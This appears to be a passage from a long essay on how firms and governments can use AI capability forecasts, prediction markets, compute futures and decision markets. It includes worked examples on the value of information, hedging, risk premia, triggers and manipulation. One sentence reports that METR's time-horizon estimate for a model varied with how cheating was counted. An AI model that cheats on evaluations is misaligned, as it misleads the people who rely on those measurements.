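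Waiting is valuable only if the evidence arrives in time. If a year of new evidence would move the probability only to 55% or 45%, waiting would be worth just $2 million. Anyone who waited for Metaculus to forecast an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have learned of the breakthrough at the same time as their competitors.

### What better information is worth

The firm could instead pay for a better forecast now. Let P be its probability after it has read the new forecast. The most it should pay is

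average of max(0, 100P − 40), minus max(0, 100p − 40)

where "max" means that the firm invests only if it expects a profit.

Suppose the firm starts at 50%, has to invest now or never, and can buy a report that gives a yes-or-no answer and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. After a yes, the firm's probability rises to 70% and it expects to make $30 million. After a no, the probability falls to 30% and it doesn't invest. The two answers are equally likely, so the firm expects to make $15 million on average with the report, $5 million more than without it.

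A report that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing to this firm, which starts at 50%, because a negative report would lower its probability to 40%, where it gains nothing by changing its decision. The same report would be worth about $2.4 million to a firm that started at 45%, because a negative report would lower its probability to 35%. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only $20 million to the firm that starts at 50%, so it should spend no more than that on research of any kind.

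An accurate report can also be worthless if it only repeats a market price the firm has already seen, because P then equals p. The firm should try cheap independent sources first. For example, it could test today's AI models on some old banking software and count how often they succeed, which would probably cost far less than $5 million.

### Writing the question

Public exchanges are unlikely to list a contract on replacing encryption in banking software. The firm will probably have to write its own question for a panel, an AI forecaster or an internal market. It might ask:

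*By December 31, 2028, will an AI system on sale to businesses correctly replace the encryption in at least 80 of 100 unpublished banking programs, without human changes to its code?*

The capability should be as close as possible to what customers will pay for, so the test uses banking programs rather than a general coding leaderboard. The threshold should come from the firm's accounts. Here it is 80, the point at which the firm could afford to have engineers fix the remaining failures. An independent laboratory, named in advance, should run the test and publish the results, because the firm's own staff may want the project to go ahead.

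The number of problems in a benchmark also matters. In late 2025, LEAP's organisers asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the organisers published the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Experts had again underestimated AI, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one more correct answer would have added nearly seven percentage points.

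A hundred programs would reduce the role of luck but not remove it. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run would still score below 80 in nearly half of tests. If the laboratory repeats the test every three months, a slightly weaker system will probably pass eventually, so the firm might require two passes in a row. The rules should also state whether a later, lower score can cancel an earlier pass. LiveCodeBench's problems change over time, and LEAP's organisers treated the 33% as a minimum for the final result, even if models score lower on later sets of problems.

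Finally, the question needs a fallback in case the benchmark disappears or becomes too easy. When Cotra made her 24-hour forecast, she noted on Planned Obsolescence that METR would need new tasks to measure a time horizon that long accurately, and these would somewhat change what it was measuring. The firm could keep a second set of 100 programs sealed and name three specialists to run the test if the laboratory stops running it. If they can't, the question should be void, which is better than having someone guess the answer afterwards.

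### From a capability to revenue

The original calculation assumed that the firm would earn its $100 million as soon as AI could do the work. But the AI also has to be cheap enough to run, banks have to buy the service, and the firm has to be able to deliver it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI passes the test. If it does, there is a 90% chance that running it is affordable. If it is affordable, there is an 80% chance that enough banks buy the service, and if they do, an 85% chance that the firm can deliver it. The chance of earning the $100 million is

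0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 37%

which is below the break-even point. With these figures, the firm needs the chance of AI passing the test to be at least 65%. A market could help with the first figure, but the firm will learn more about the others from its customers and its own engineers.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 show why these questions should be separate. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in a forecasting survey but underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies, expecting $17 billion a year by December 2025 when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of this error may have come from the survey, which put revenue a year earlier at about $4.5 billion, while a friend of Cotra's later estimated $6.4 billion. Even from that higher starting point, her growth rate would have given only about $24 billion. A firm that used her benchmark forecasts as a guide to sales would have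 adjusted its plans in the wrong direction.

More capable AI can also be bad for the firm. If a general-purpose AI model can replace encryption without any special software, banks may do the work themselves. A rise in the forecast from 60% to 90% might then be bad news, because the progress that makes the service possible could also mean that banks don't need to buy it. The firm needs to re-estimate the $100 million whenever the probability changes a lot.

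### When 33 cents means 50%

Suppose an exchange lists the firm's question. If the milestone would make traders richer, the contract could trade at 33 cents even if they all believe the chance is 50%. A firm that treats the price as a probability might then conclude that the chance is below its break-even point.

Many people who trade AI contracts probably own AI shares or work in the industry. If AI reaches the milestone, they will have more money and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Let k be the value of an extra dollar to traders if AI reaches the milestone, relative to its value if AI does not. Ignoring fees and the wait for payment, the fair price is

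pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With p at 50% and k at 0.5, the fair price is 0.25/0.75, or about 33 cents. A buyer at that price has an even chance of winning 67 cents or losing 33. The possible gain and loss balance because each dollar won is worth only half as much to the buyer as each dollar lost. Economists call the gap between 33 and 50 cents a risk premium. If most traders expected to lose their jobs to AI, the fair price would instead be above 50 cents. With k at 2, it would be 67 cents.

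The effect is probably much smaller for most contracts. If a dollar's value to traders is inversely proportional to their wealth, as is commonly assumed, they would have to become twice as rich for k to be 0.5. A test of banking software is very unlikely to do that, and even if it made them 5% richer, the price would be about 49 cents. A contract on AGI could be affected far more, although traders whose wealth didn't depend on AI would gain by buying at 33 cents and might push the price back up.

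Even if the firm knew the true probability was 50%, investing would not always be right. If its owners have most of their wealth in AI shares, they too will value the project's $100 million less, because they will receive it when they are already rich. To them, the project is worth $33 million, which is less than its cost. Owners whose wealth does not depend on AI should use the 50% and invest. HSBC should also use 50% if it only wants to know how likely such a tool is to exist by 2029.

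### Hedging with event contracts

A firm that invests could use event contracts as insurance. For example, it could buy 40 million "no" contracts at 50 cents each, for $20 million. Each contract would pay $1 if AI does not reach the milestone.

| What happens | Profit without the hedge | Profit with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone and banks buy | $60 million | $40 million |
| AI does not reach the milestone | −$40 million | −$20 million |
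| AI reaches the milestone but banks don't buy | −$40 million | −$60 million |

The hedge halves the loss if the technology fails, but makes the loss 50% larger if the technology works and customers don't buy. This is because the contract pays according to a test of AI, while the firm's losses depend on its sales. A contract on the firm's sales would track those losses better, but few people would bet against a company that controls much of the outcome.

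In practice, the firm could not buy this much insurance, because AI milestone contracts attract far too little trading. Kalshi's $25,000 accountability level for its best-model contract is about 0.1% of the $20 million needed. Trying to buy more would push up the price of the hedge and might reveal the firm's plans. The firm would also need $60 million at the start instead of $40 million.

No company appears to have publicly described using an AI milestone market to make or hedge an investment. Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, thinks public prediction markets most clearly benefit energy traders and shipping companies, because of contracts on the 2026 Iran war. He also sees value in a group of 196 tariff markets, which had $144 million in trading. An importer can use a tariff rate directly in a budget, but a ranking on an AI leaderboard rarely corresponds to a particular cost or sale. Some companies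 may be using AI contracts privately, since a firm with a useful forecast would have little reason to tell its competitors.

### Shares and forecasts of company values

Shares in AI companies trade in far larger amounts, so a firm could take a big position without moving the price much. If it expected these shares to fall by 30% should AI miss the milestone, it could borrow and sell about $133 million of them and gain $40 million by buying them back after the fall. But share prices depend on profits, interest rates and competition as well as AI capability. If AI missed the milestone while AI companies' sales boomed, the firm could lose money on both the project and the shares. In Cotra's results for 2025, benchmark results were weaker and revenue was stronger than she expected, which suggests that this is a realistic danger.

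LEAP's experts forecast the value of leading AI companies per employee. Their median forecast rises from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $20 million at the end of 2030 and $32 million at the end of 2040. They were very uncertain even about 2026, for which the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The ratio can rise because a company becomes more valuable or because it cuts staff, so it is little help in predicting whether banks will buy a particular service.

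The panel also forecast when there would be at least three companies worth $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees each. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The software firm can use this as a rough guide to how soon a tiny competitor might undercut it.

LEAP's infrastructure forecast is more useful for estimating costs. The median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Superforecasters expect 86. Both forecasts are within the International Energy Agency's range of 62–108. More capacity should make computing cheaper, unless demand grows even faster. In explaining their forecasts, some panelists described the rapid construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue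 to justify company valuations. The firm can use these forecasts in its budget, but not to hedge against a loss.

### Computing-power futures

Futures on computing power would let the firm insure against changes in one cost, the rent on the chips that run its AI. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes two planned contracts, based on the hourly rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each covers 730 hours, or one chip for a month, and settles in cash, so the buyer receives money rather than access to a machine. Traders could choose any month up to three years ahead.

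Suppose the firm will need 1,000 chips for one month in 2028 and buys 1,000 contracts at $3 an hour. If the rental price rises to $4, the contracts pay 1,000 chips × 730 hours × $1 = $730,000, which covers the increase in rent. If the price falls to $2, the firm loses $730,000 on the contracts but saves the same amount on rent. Either way, it pays about $3 an hour for each chip.

The futures price would be a poor forecast of the AI milestone. Rents might rise because AI had become more useful and more people wanted to run it, or because a shortage of chips was holding AI back. A more efficient model could reach the milestone while reducing the demand for chips.

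No American exchange appears to have been trading compute futures by mid-November 2026. CME had planned to start on October 5 (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026), and Intercontinental Exchange and Architect Financial Technologies had announced rival plans in May (Willkie, *Great Question, Let's Break It Down*, 2026). In August, however, the CFTC stopped exchanges from listing such products until it had consulted the public. Hedgeweek reported on October 21 that CME, Intercontinental Exchange, Architect and Nodal were all awaiting approval (*Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*). Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval on November 18 (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026).

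Kalshi had offered a similar product, and CME's chief executive complained about the long review of his own company's contracts (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi has since withdrawn the product. Hedgeweek attributes the withdrawal to the CFTC's decision, while *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026) reports that the administration ordered it over national security concerns. Both the decision and the order may have played a part.

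The regulator's doubts are mostly about the rental prices. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that most deals are private and that prices vary dramatically between suppliers, regions and types of contract. Some published indices rely partly on rates that suppliers set. A supplier that had sold 10,000 of CME's contracts would gain $73,000 for every cent the index fell, so it would have a reason to cut its advertised price for a few days while charging private customers the same as before. The CFTC asked what could prevent this, and whether exchanges should limit each trader's position.

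Companies can already hedge computing prices through private deals. Bulusu (2026), in *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option*, reports that Hyperbolic, a computing marketplace, used an option to protect $5 million of rental revenue from B200 chips. The buyer of an option pays a fee and receives a payout only if the price passes an agreed level. The software firm could seek a similar deal to cap its costs, but it would have to find a counterparty and negotiate the terms itself.

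Even a perfect hedge against rental prices would not help if AI missed the milestone and the firm no longer needed the chips. Hyperbolic's chief executive, Jasper Zhang, makes this point in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). He proposes a market in which companies could resell computing time they had reserved. The problem is real, though Zhang's company could profit from such a market. The resale price might be low when the firm needed to sell, because other companies that had bet on the same milestone would be selling too.

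## Using AI forecasts in public policy

A software firm can usually treat an AI milestone as outside its control, but a government may change the outcome by responding to the forecast. For example, if officials pass a rule because they fear a disaster, the rule might prevent it. Officials also act for people who disagree about how much growth to give up for safety, which no forecast can settle.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want officials to use AGI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, rather than to plan around a single date. The language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of their report. That is no reason to dismiss the advice, but a government that follows it and then asks the same models for a forecast has not consulted two independent sources.

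### Deciding what to watch

Some preparation is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical staff and learning how to test AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting at which members of Congress and security experts discussed such "no-regrets" actions and the warning signs that might justify more. Other measures make sense only if AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues reject the simple argument that preparing too early always does less harm than preparing too late. A badly designed rule can protect large companies from smaller rivals or hold back AI tools that defend against attacks, and these harms are harder to see than a disaster.

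One recommendation is for officials to set triggers, which are observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. Examples include an AI system becoming able to complete a several-week software project on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require revising plans based on slow progress.

The right trigger depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should be triggered by tests of what models can do, ideally before release. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of job losses, but the systems that deliver it take years to build, so building them has to start earlier. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and training continuously, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

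### A trigger worked through

Suppose an agency may need to require developers to test their models before release, and the rule would take a year to draft. In November, METR estimated that AI could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI will be able to do two-week tasks around March 2027. If the agency starts drafting only then, it will finish in March 2028, when AI would be able to do tasks of about 20 weeks on the same trend. The trend may well slow, but the agency would still be regulating systems much more capable than the one that prompted it to act.

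A forecast can give earlier warning, but with more false alarms. The figures below are invented and cover 100 similar situations. In 20 of them, a dangerous capability arrives within the next two years.

| What sets off the alarm | Arrivals with an alarm | Arrivals missed | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A panel gives at least a 20% chance | 18 | 2 | 26 | At least a year |
| A panel gives at least a 50% chance | 12 | 8 | 8 | At least a year |
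| A model passes a capability test | 19 | 1 | 2 | None |

Suppose drafting a rule costs $1 million, and having no rule ready when the capability arrives costs the public $20 million. With the 20% trigger, the agency drafts 44 times and misses two arrivals, for a total of $84 million. With the 50% trigger, the total is $180 million. If the agency waits for a model to pass the test, it is too late in all 20 cases, and the total is $421 million. Drafting a rule every time would cost $100 million, only $16 million more than the best trigger.

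The better trigger changes when the agency is deciding whether to bring the rule into force. If each false alarm costs companies $30 million in unnecessary testing, false alarms would cost $780 million in total with the 20% trigger but only $60 million with the capability test. The agency should therefore start drafting when the forecast rises and impose the rule when a model passes the test. A company would also have good grounds to object to a rule imposed because a panel changed its forecast, since such changes can reverse. The Metaculus date for general AI became three and a half years later in 2025 and then mostly returned to where it had been.

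Measured results need careful definitions too. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. If the agency had set its trigger at 80 hours (two working weeks), only the last figure would have exceeded it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near-perfectly on tests meant to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy. Officials struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances they cannot foresee. But officials can ignore a trigger that requires nothing of them. An agency could commit to publishing a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of an alarm, even if it decides that no action is necessary.

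### Will governments restrict AI releases?

Companies also need to forecast what governments will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that its LEAP panel made between May 19 and June 10. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

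Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to new European powers that would take effect in August and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of blocking releases.

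On June 12, two days after LEAP's survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count toward LEAP's forecast because both models were already out. Losing access would have mattered more than a delayed launch to a foreign bank that relied on one of them. A planner who used the forecast as a measure of political risk would have left out the kind of restriction that happened first.

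The panel does not seem to think that governments will wait for a catastrophe before restricting AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, compared with a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the gap is large.

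### Letting a market choose the policy

Under the RAND approach, officials weigh forecasts along with their values, budgets and tolerance for risk. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes giving forecasts much more power. Elected representatives would still set the goals by defining a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with GDP and adding health, leisure and the environment. If betting market prices clearly implied that a proposal would raise this measure, the proposal would become law.

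Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people know to be harmful, and that a market pays those people to correct its prices. He cites Hewlett-Packard's internal markets as evidence of accuracy, but they were only modestly more accurate than the company's official forecasts. Their traders also predicted only how many products the company would sell, not how sales would change under a different policy.

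To compare policies, an exchange can use conditional markets, in which trades count only if a stated condition is met. Suppose someone pays 21 cents for a contract conditional on Congress passing a testing rule. If Congress doesn't pass the rule, the exchange refunds the 21 cents. If Congress passes it, the contract pays $1 if AI causes a major disaster within five years, and nothing otherwise. Because the buyer gets a refund if the rule doesn't pass, the price should match the chance of a disaster if it does. A second market estimates the chance of a disaster without the rule.

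The refunds reduce the incentive to correct a bad price. If a trader thinks the 21-cent contract is worth 26 cents but sees only a 24% chance that the rule will pass, the expected gain is 0.24 × 5, or 1.2 cents. Leaving 21 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn 0.84 cents in the first year. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the play-money site, raises the same problem.

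Metaculus has tried conditional questions without trading, asking what will happen if a policy passes. Asterisk reports that the people who might use the answers have not done so, and that forecasters face serious technical barriers. Part of the difficulty may be that forecasters have to consider two futures but can be scored on only one. This record is discouraging for a method that Sarma and colleagues recommend. However, RAND's researchers want senior officials to build the questions into planning, which Metaculus could not arrange by itself.

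### How a helpful rule can look harmful

Even a perfectly accurate conditional market can mislead a government about what its policy would do. Suppose a serious AI incident, such as a large cyberattack, occurs in 20% of possible futures. Congress passes an AI testing rule in 80% of those futures and in 10% of the rest. The rule reduces the chance of a later disaster from 40% to 30% after an incident, and from 5% to 4% otherwise. The market would put the chance of disaster at about 21% if the rule passes and 7% if it doesn't. The rule appears to increase the risk because Congress is more likely to pass it after an incident, when disaster is already more likely.

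| | Futures | Chance of disaster | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, rule passes | 160 | 30% | 48 |
| Incident, no rule | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| No incident, rule passes | 80 | 4% | 3.2 |
| No incident, no rule | 720 | 5% | 36 |

Congress passes the rule in 240 futures, which have 51.2 disasters, a rate of about 21%. The other 760 futures have 52 disasters, a rate of about 7%. Well-informed traders would price the two contracts at 21 and 7 cents. A government that attributed the difference to the rule would conclude that testing triples the danger.

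In fact the rule helps in every future. There would be 200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.04 = 92 disasters if Congress always passed the rule and 120 if it never did, so the rule lowers the risk from 12% to 9.2%. The prices make the rule look harmful because Congress usually acts when the world is already more dangerous, just as people who see a doctor are sicker on average than people who don't.

LEAP's own conditional forecasts need the same care. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute says such comparisons partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, so a government that slowed AI down without changing those things might not reduce the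 risk fivefold.

### Proposed cures

One remedy is to ask separate questions about futures with and without an incident. After an incident, the prices should be 30 cents with the rule and 40 without, which correctly favors the rule. This works only if the organisers have identified everything that affects both the danger and whether the rule is adopted. It also divides traders among more markets. An incident without a rule occurs in only 4% of futures, so the exchange would refund that market's trades 96% of the time.

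Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the problem arises only when decision-makers use information that the price doesn't reflect. He proposes announcing the time of the decision in advance, using the price from just before it, and allowing trades by people who know what the decision-makers know. In the example, Congress would look at prices taken after everyone had learned about the incident, and would see prices of 30 and 40 cents. But if legislators had received a secret briefing about another attack, traders would take a vote for the rule as a sign of danger, and the bias would return. Letting the legislators trade would reveal what they knew, but this conflicts with the exchanges' new bans on insider trading and with keeping the briefing secret.

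Even when a decision depends only on market prices, the market can favour the worse option. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates this with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 for heads, and refunds trades on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. They will win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

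A Manifold user ran this market, and the truth about coin B was due to come out a day before it closed. B's price rose to about 90%. The final choice would still have been correct, because by then everybody knew which kind of coin B was. But Dynomight also described a version that closes at an unpredictable time, in which even the last price could mislead.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then learn something, and then the organiser decides. He proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. This is convincing for a company board that can vote on a fixed date, but harder to apply to a legislature, which can amend a bill overnight and whose members may learn something new just before the vote.

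Randomised decisions deal with hidden information more reliably. If a lottery sometimes determines whether the rule passes, its passage in those cases is not evidence of how dangerous the world is. Hanson suggests a more limited version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes a government would otherwise have adopted. In the example, that means rejecting the rule in 12 of the 240 futures where Congress wanted it. This raises the ordinary price without the rule only slightly, from 6.8 to 7.2 cents, so the market has to be conditional on the lottery itself, as a reader of Hanson's post suggested. Disaster follows in 28% of the futures where the lottery blocks the rule, compared with 21% of those where Congress wanted the rule and got it. This comparison shows that the rule helps, but the exchange would refund trades on the lottery contract in almost 99% of futures.

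When market prices determine a decision, honest forecasting is always traders' best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates this theorem, which Chen and colleagues published in 2011. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, as long as they trust that no option is excluded.

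*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) points out that a government using a decision market with random choice must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse, and that making this rare exposes it to large losses. One way to keep incentives equal is to divide each payment by the chance of choosing the option it depends on. If the chance is 5%, a reward of $1 becomes $20, and if it is 1%, the reward becomes $100. Few ministers would want to explain after a disaster that a lottery had blocked a safety rule. A lottery over which companies an agency tests first would be easier to defend, and officials could compare safety failures directly, with or without a market.

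Wang and Pfeiffer propose avoiding the lottery by paying forecasters to predict something else related to the outcome. For instance, the agency could run a confidential pilot of the testing rule, pay people according to how well they predict its result, and then choose whichever policy looks best. The payments would no longer depend on the choice. In computer simulations with two options, this worked about as well as a method with access to everyone's information. The pilot would still need to be a good guide to the real policy, and the agency would have to stop forecasters from learning its result early.

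### Can someone buy a false alarm?

People who care about a policy may trade to influence it rather than to make money. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effects of such trades on prices last. In 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or did nothing. Other traders closed a quarter of the 10-point gap between the first two groups within a week, but 6.9 points remained after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

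The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more activity, and where traders could check the price against a Metaculus forecast on the same question. A follow-up using a currency exchangeable for dollars gave broadly similar results. The pushes were modest enough to look like honest opinions, so traders might resist a jump from 10% to 60% more strongly.

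Earlier evidence was more reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment in which the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But bettors have seen many horse races and roughly agree on what the odds should be, which is not true of AI policy. *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* describes a laboratory study that rewarded some traders for influencing outsiders who used the prices to make forecasts. The traders tried, but the study found no evidence that the outsiders' forecasts became less accurate. In other laboratory markets, determined and well-funded manipulators did mislead observers.

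A thin market is therefore a poor trigger on its own. If the agency starts drafting at 20%, a 5-point push would raise the price from 18% to 23%, and based on Rasooly and Rozzi's results, it would still be near 21% two months later. Someone could make the agency spend $1 million by trading a few dollars' worth of play money. The agency could require an independent panel to agree before drafting starts, or use an average price over several months.

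Conditional markets are easier to manipulate because of the refunds. Suppose the fair prices of contracts on a disaster are 9 cents with a testing rule and 12 cents without it, and the government will choose the policy with the lower price. A company that would have to spend $10 million on testing under the rule buys the "with rule" contracts until their price reaches 15 cents. The government therefore rejects the rule, and the exchange refunds the company's money. Other traders know that 15 cents is too high, but unless they can push the price back below 12, they get refunds too and earn nothing for being right. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies two conditions for costless manipulation, both present here: the exchange voids some markets, and prices help determine which ones.

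Hanson's 5% lottery would not deter this company, because the lottery only blocks rules that the government would have passed. A lottery that sometimes passed a rejected rule would make the company risk a loss, but a small one. If the chance of that were 5%, a company that spent $1 million on 15-cent contracts worth 9 cents would lose only about $20,000 on average, far less than the $10 million it hoped to save.

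### Forecasts that prevent themselves

A market can also fail when everyone trades honestly. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30% if an agency does nothing and 10% if it acts, and the agency has promised to act whenever the price reaches 20%. A price of 30% would lead the agency to act, making the true chance 10%, while a price of 10% would lead it to do nothing, making the true chance 30%. No price is accurate if the agency keeps its promise exactly. The price may settle near 20% because traders are unsure whether the agency will act, and a reader could mistake this for a moderate level of danger.

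Such forecasts are also difficult to score. If a warning leads to a rule that prevents a disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. After several such successes, an agency that only counts how often warnings come true might raise its threshold for acting and miss the next danger. It could instead ask for the chance of disaster if it does nothing, but the answer would be a conditional forecast, which again may not isolate the effect of doing nothing.

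Forecasts can also encourage the events they predict, as chip-industry roadmaps can. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up progress. An alarming official forecast of AGI might persuade a rival country to invest more.

The agency can avoid some of these problems by forecasting what AI will be able to do instead of how much harm it will cause. A plan to draft a testing rule is unlikely to affect the date when a model first completes a two-week project, so the panel can give an honest forecast of that date without guessing how the agency will respond. The agency can then check the forecast against a test result, even if its rule prevents every disaster the panel feared.
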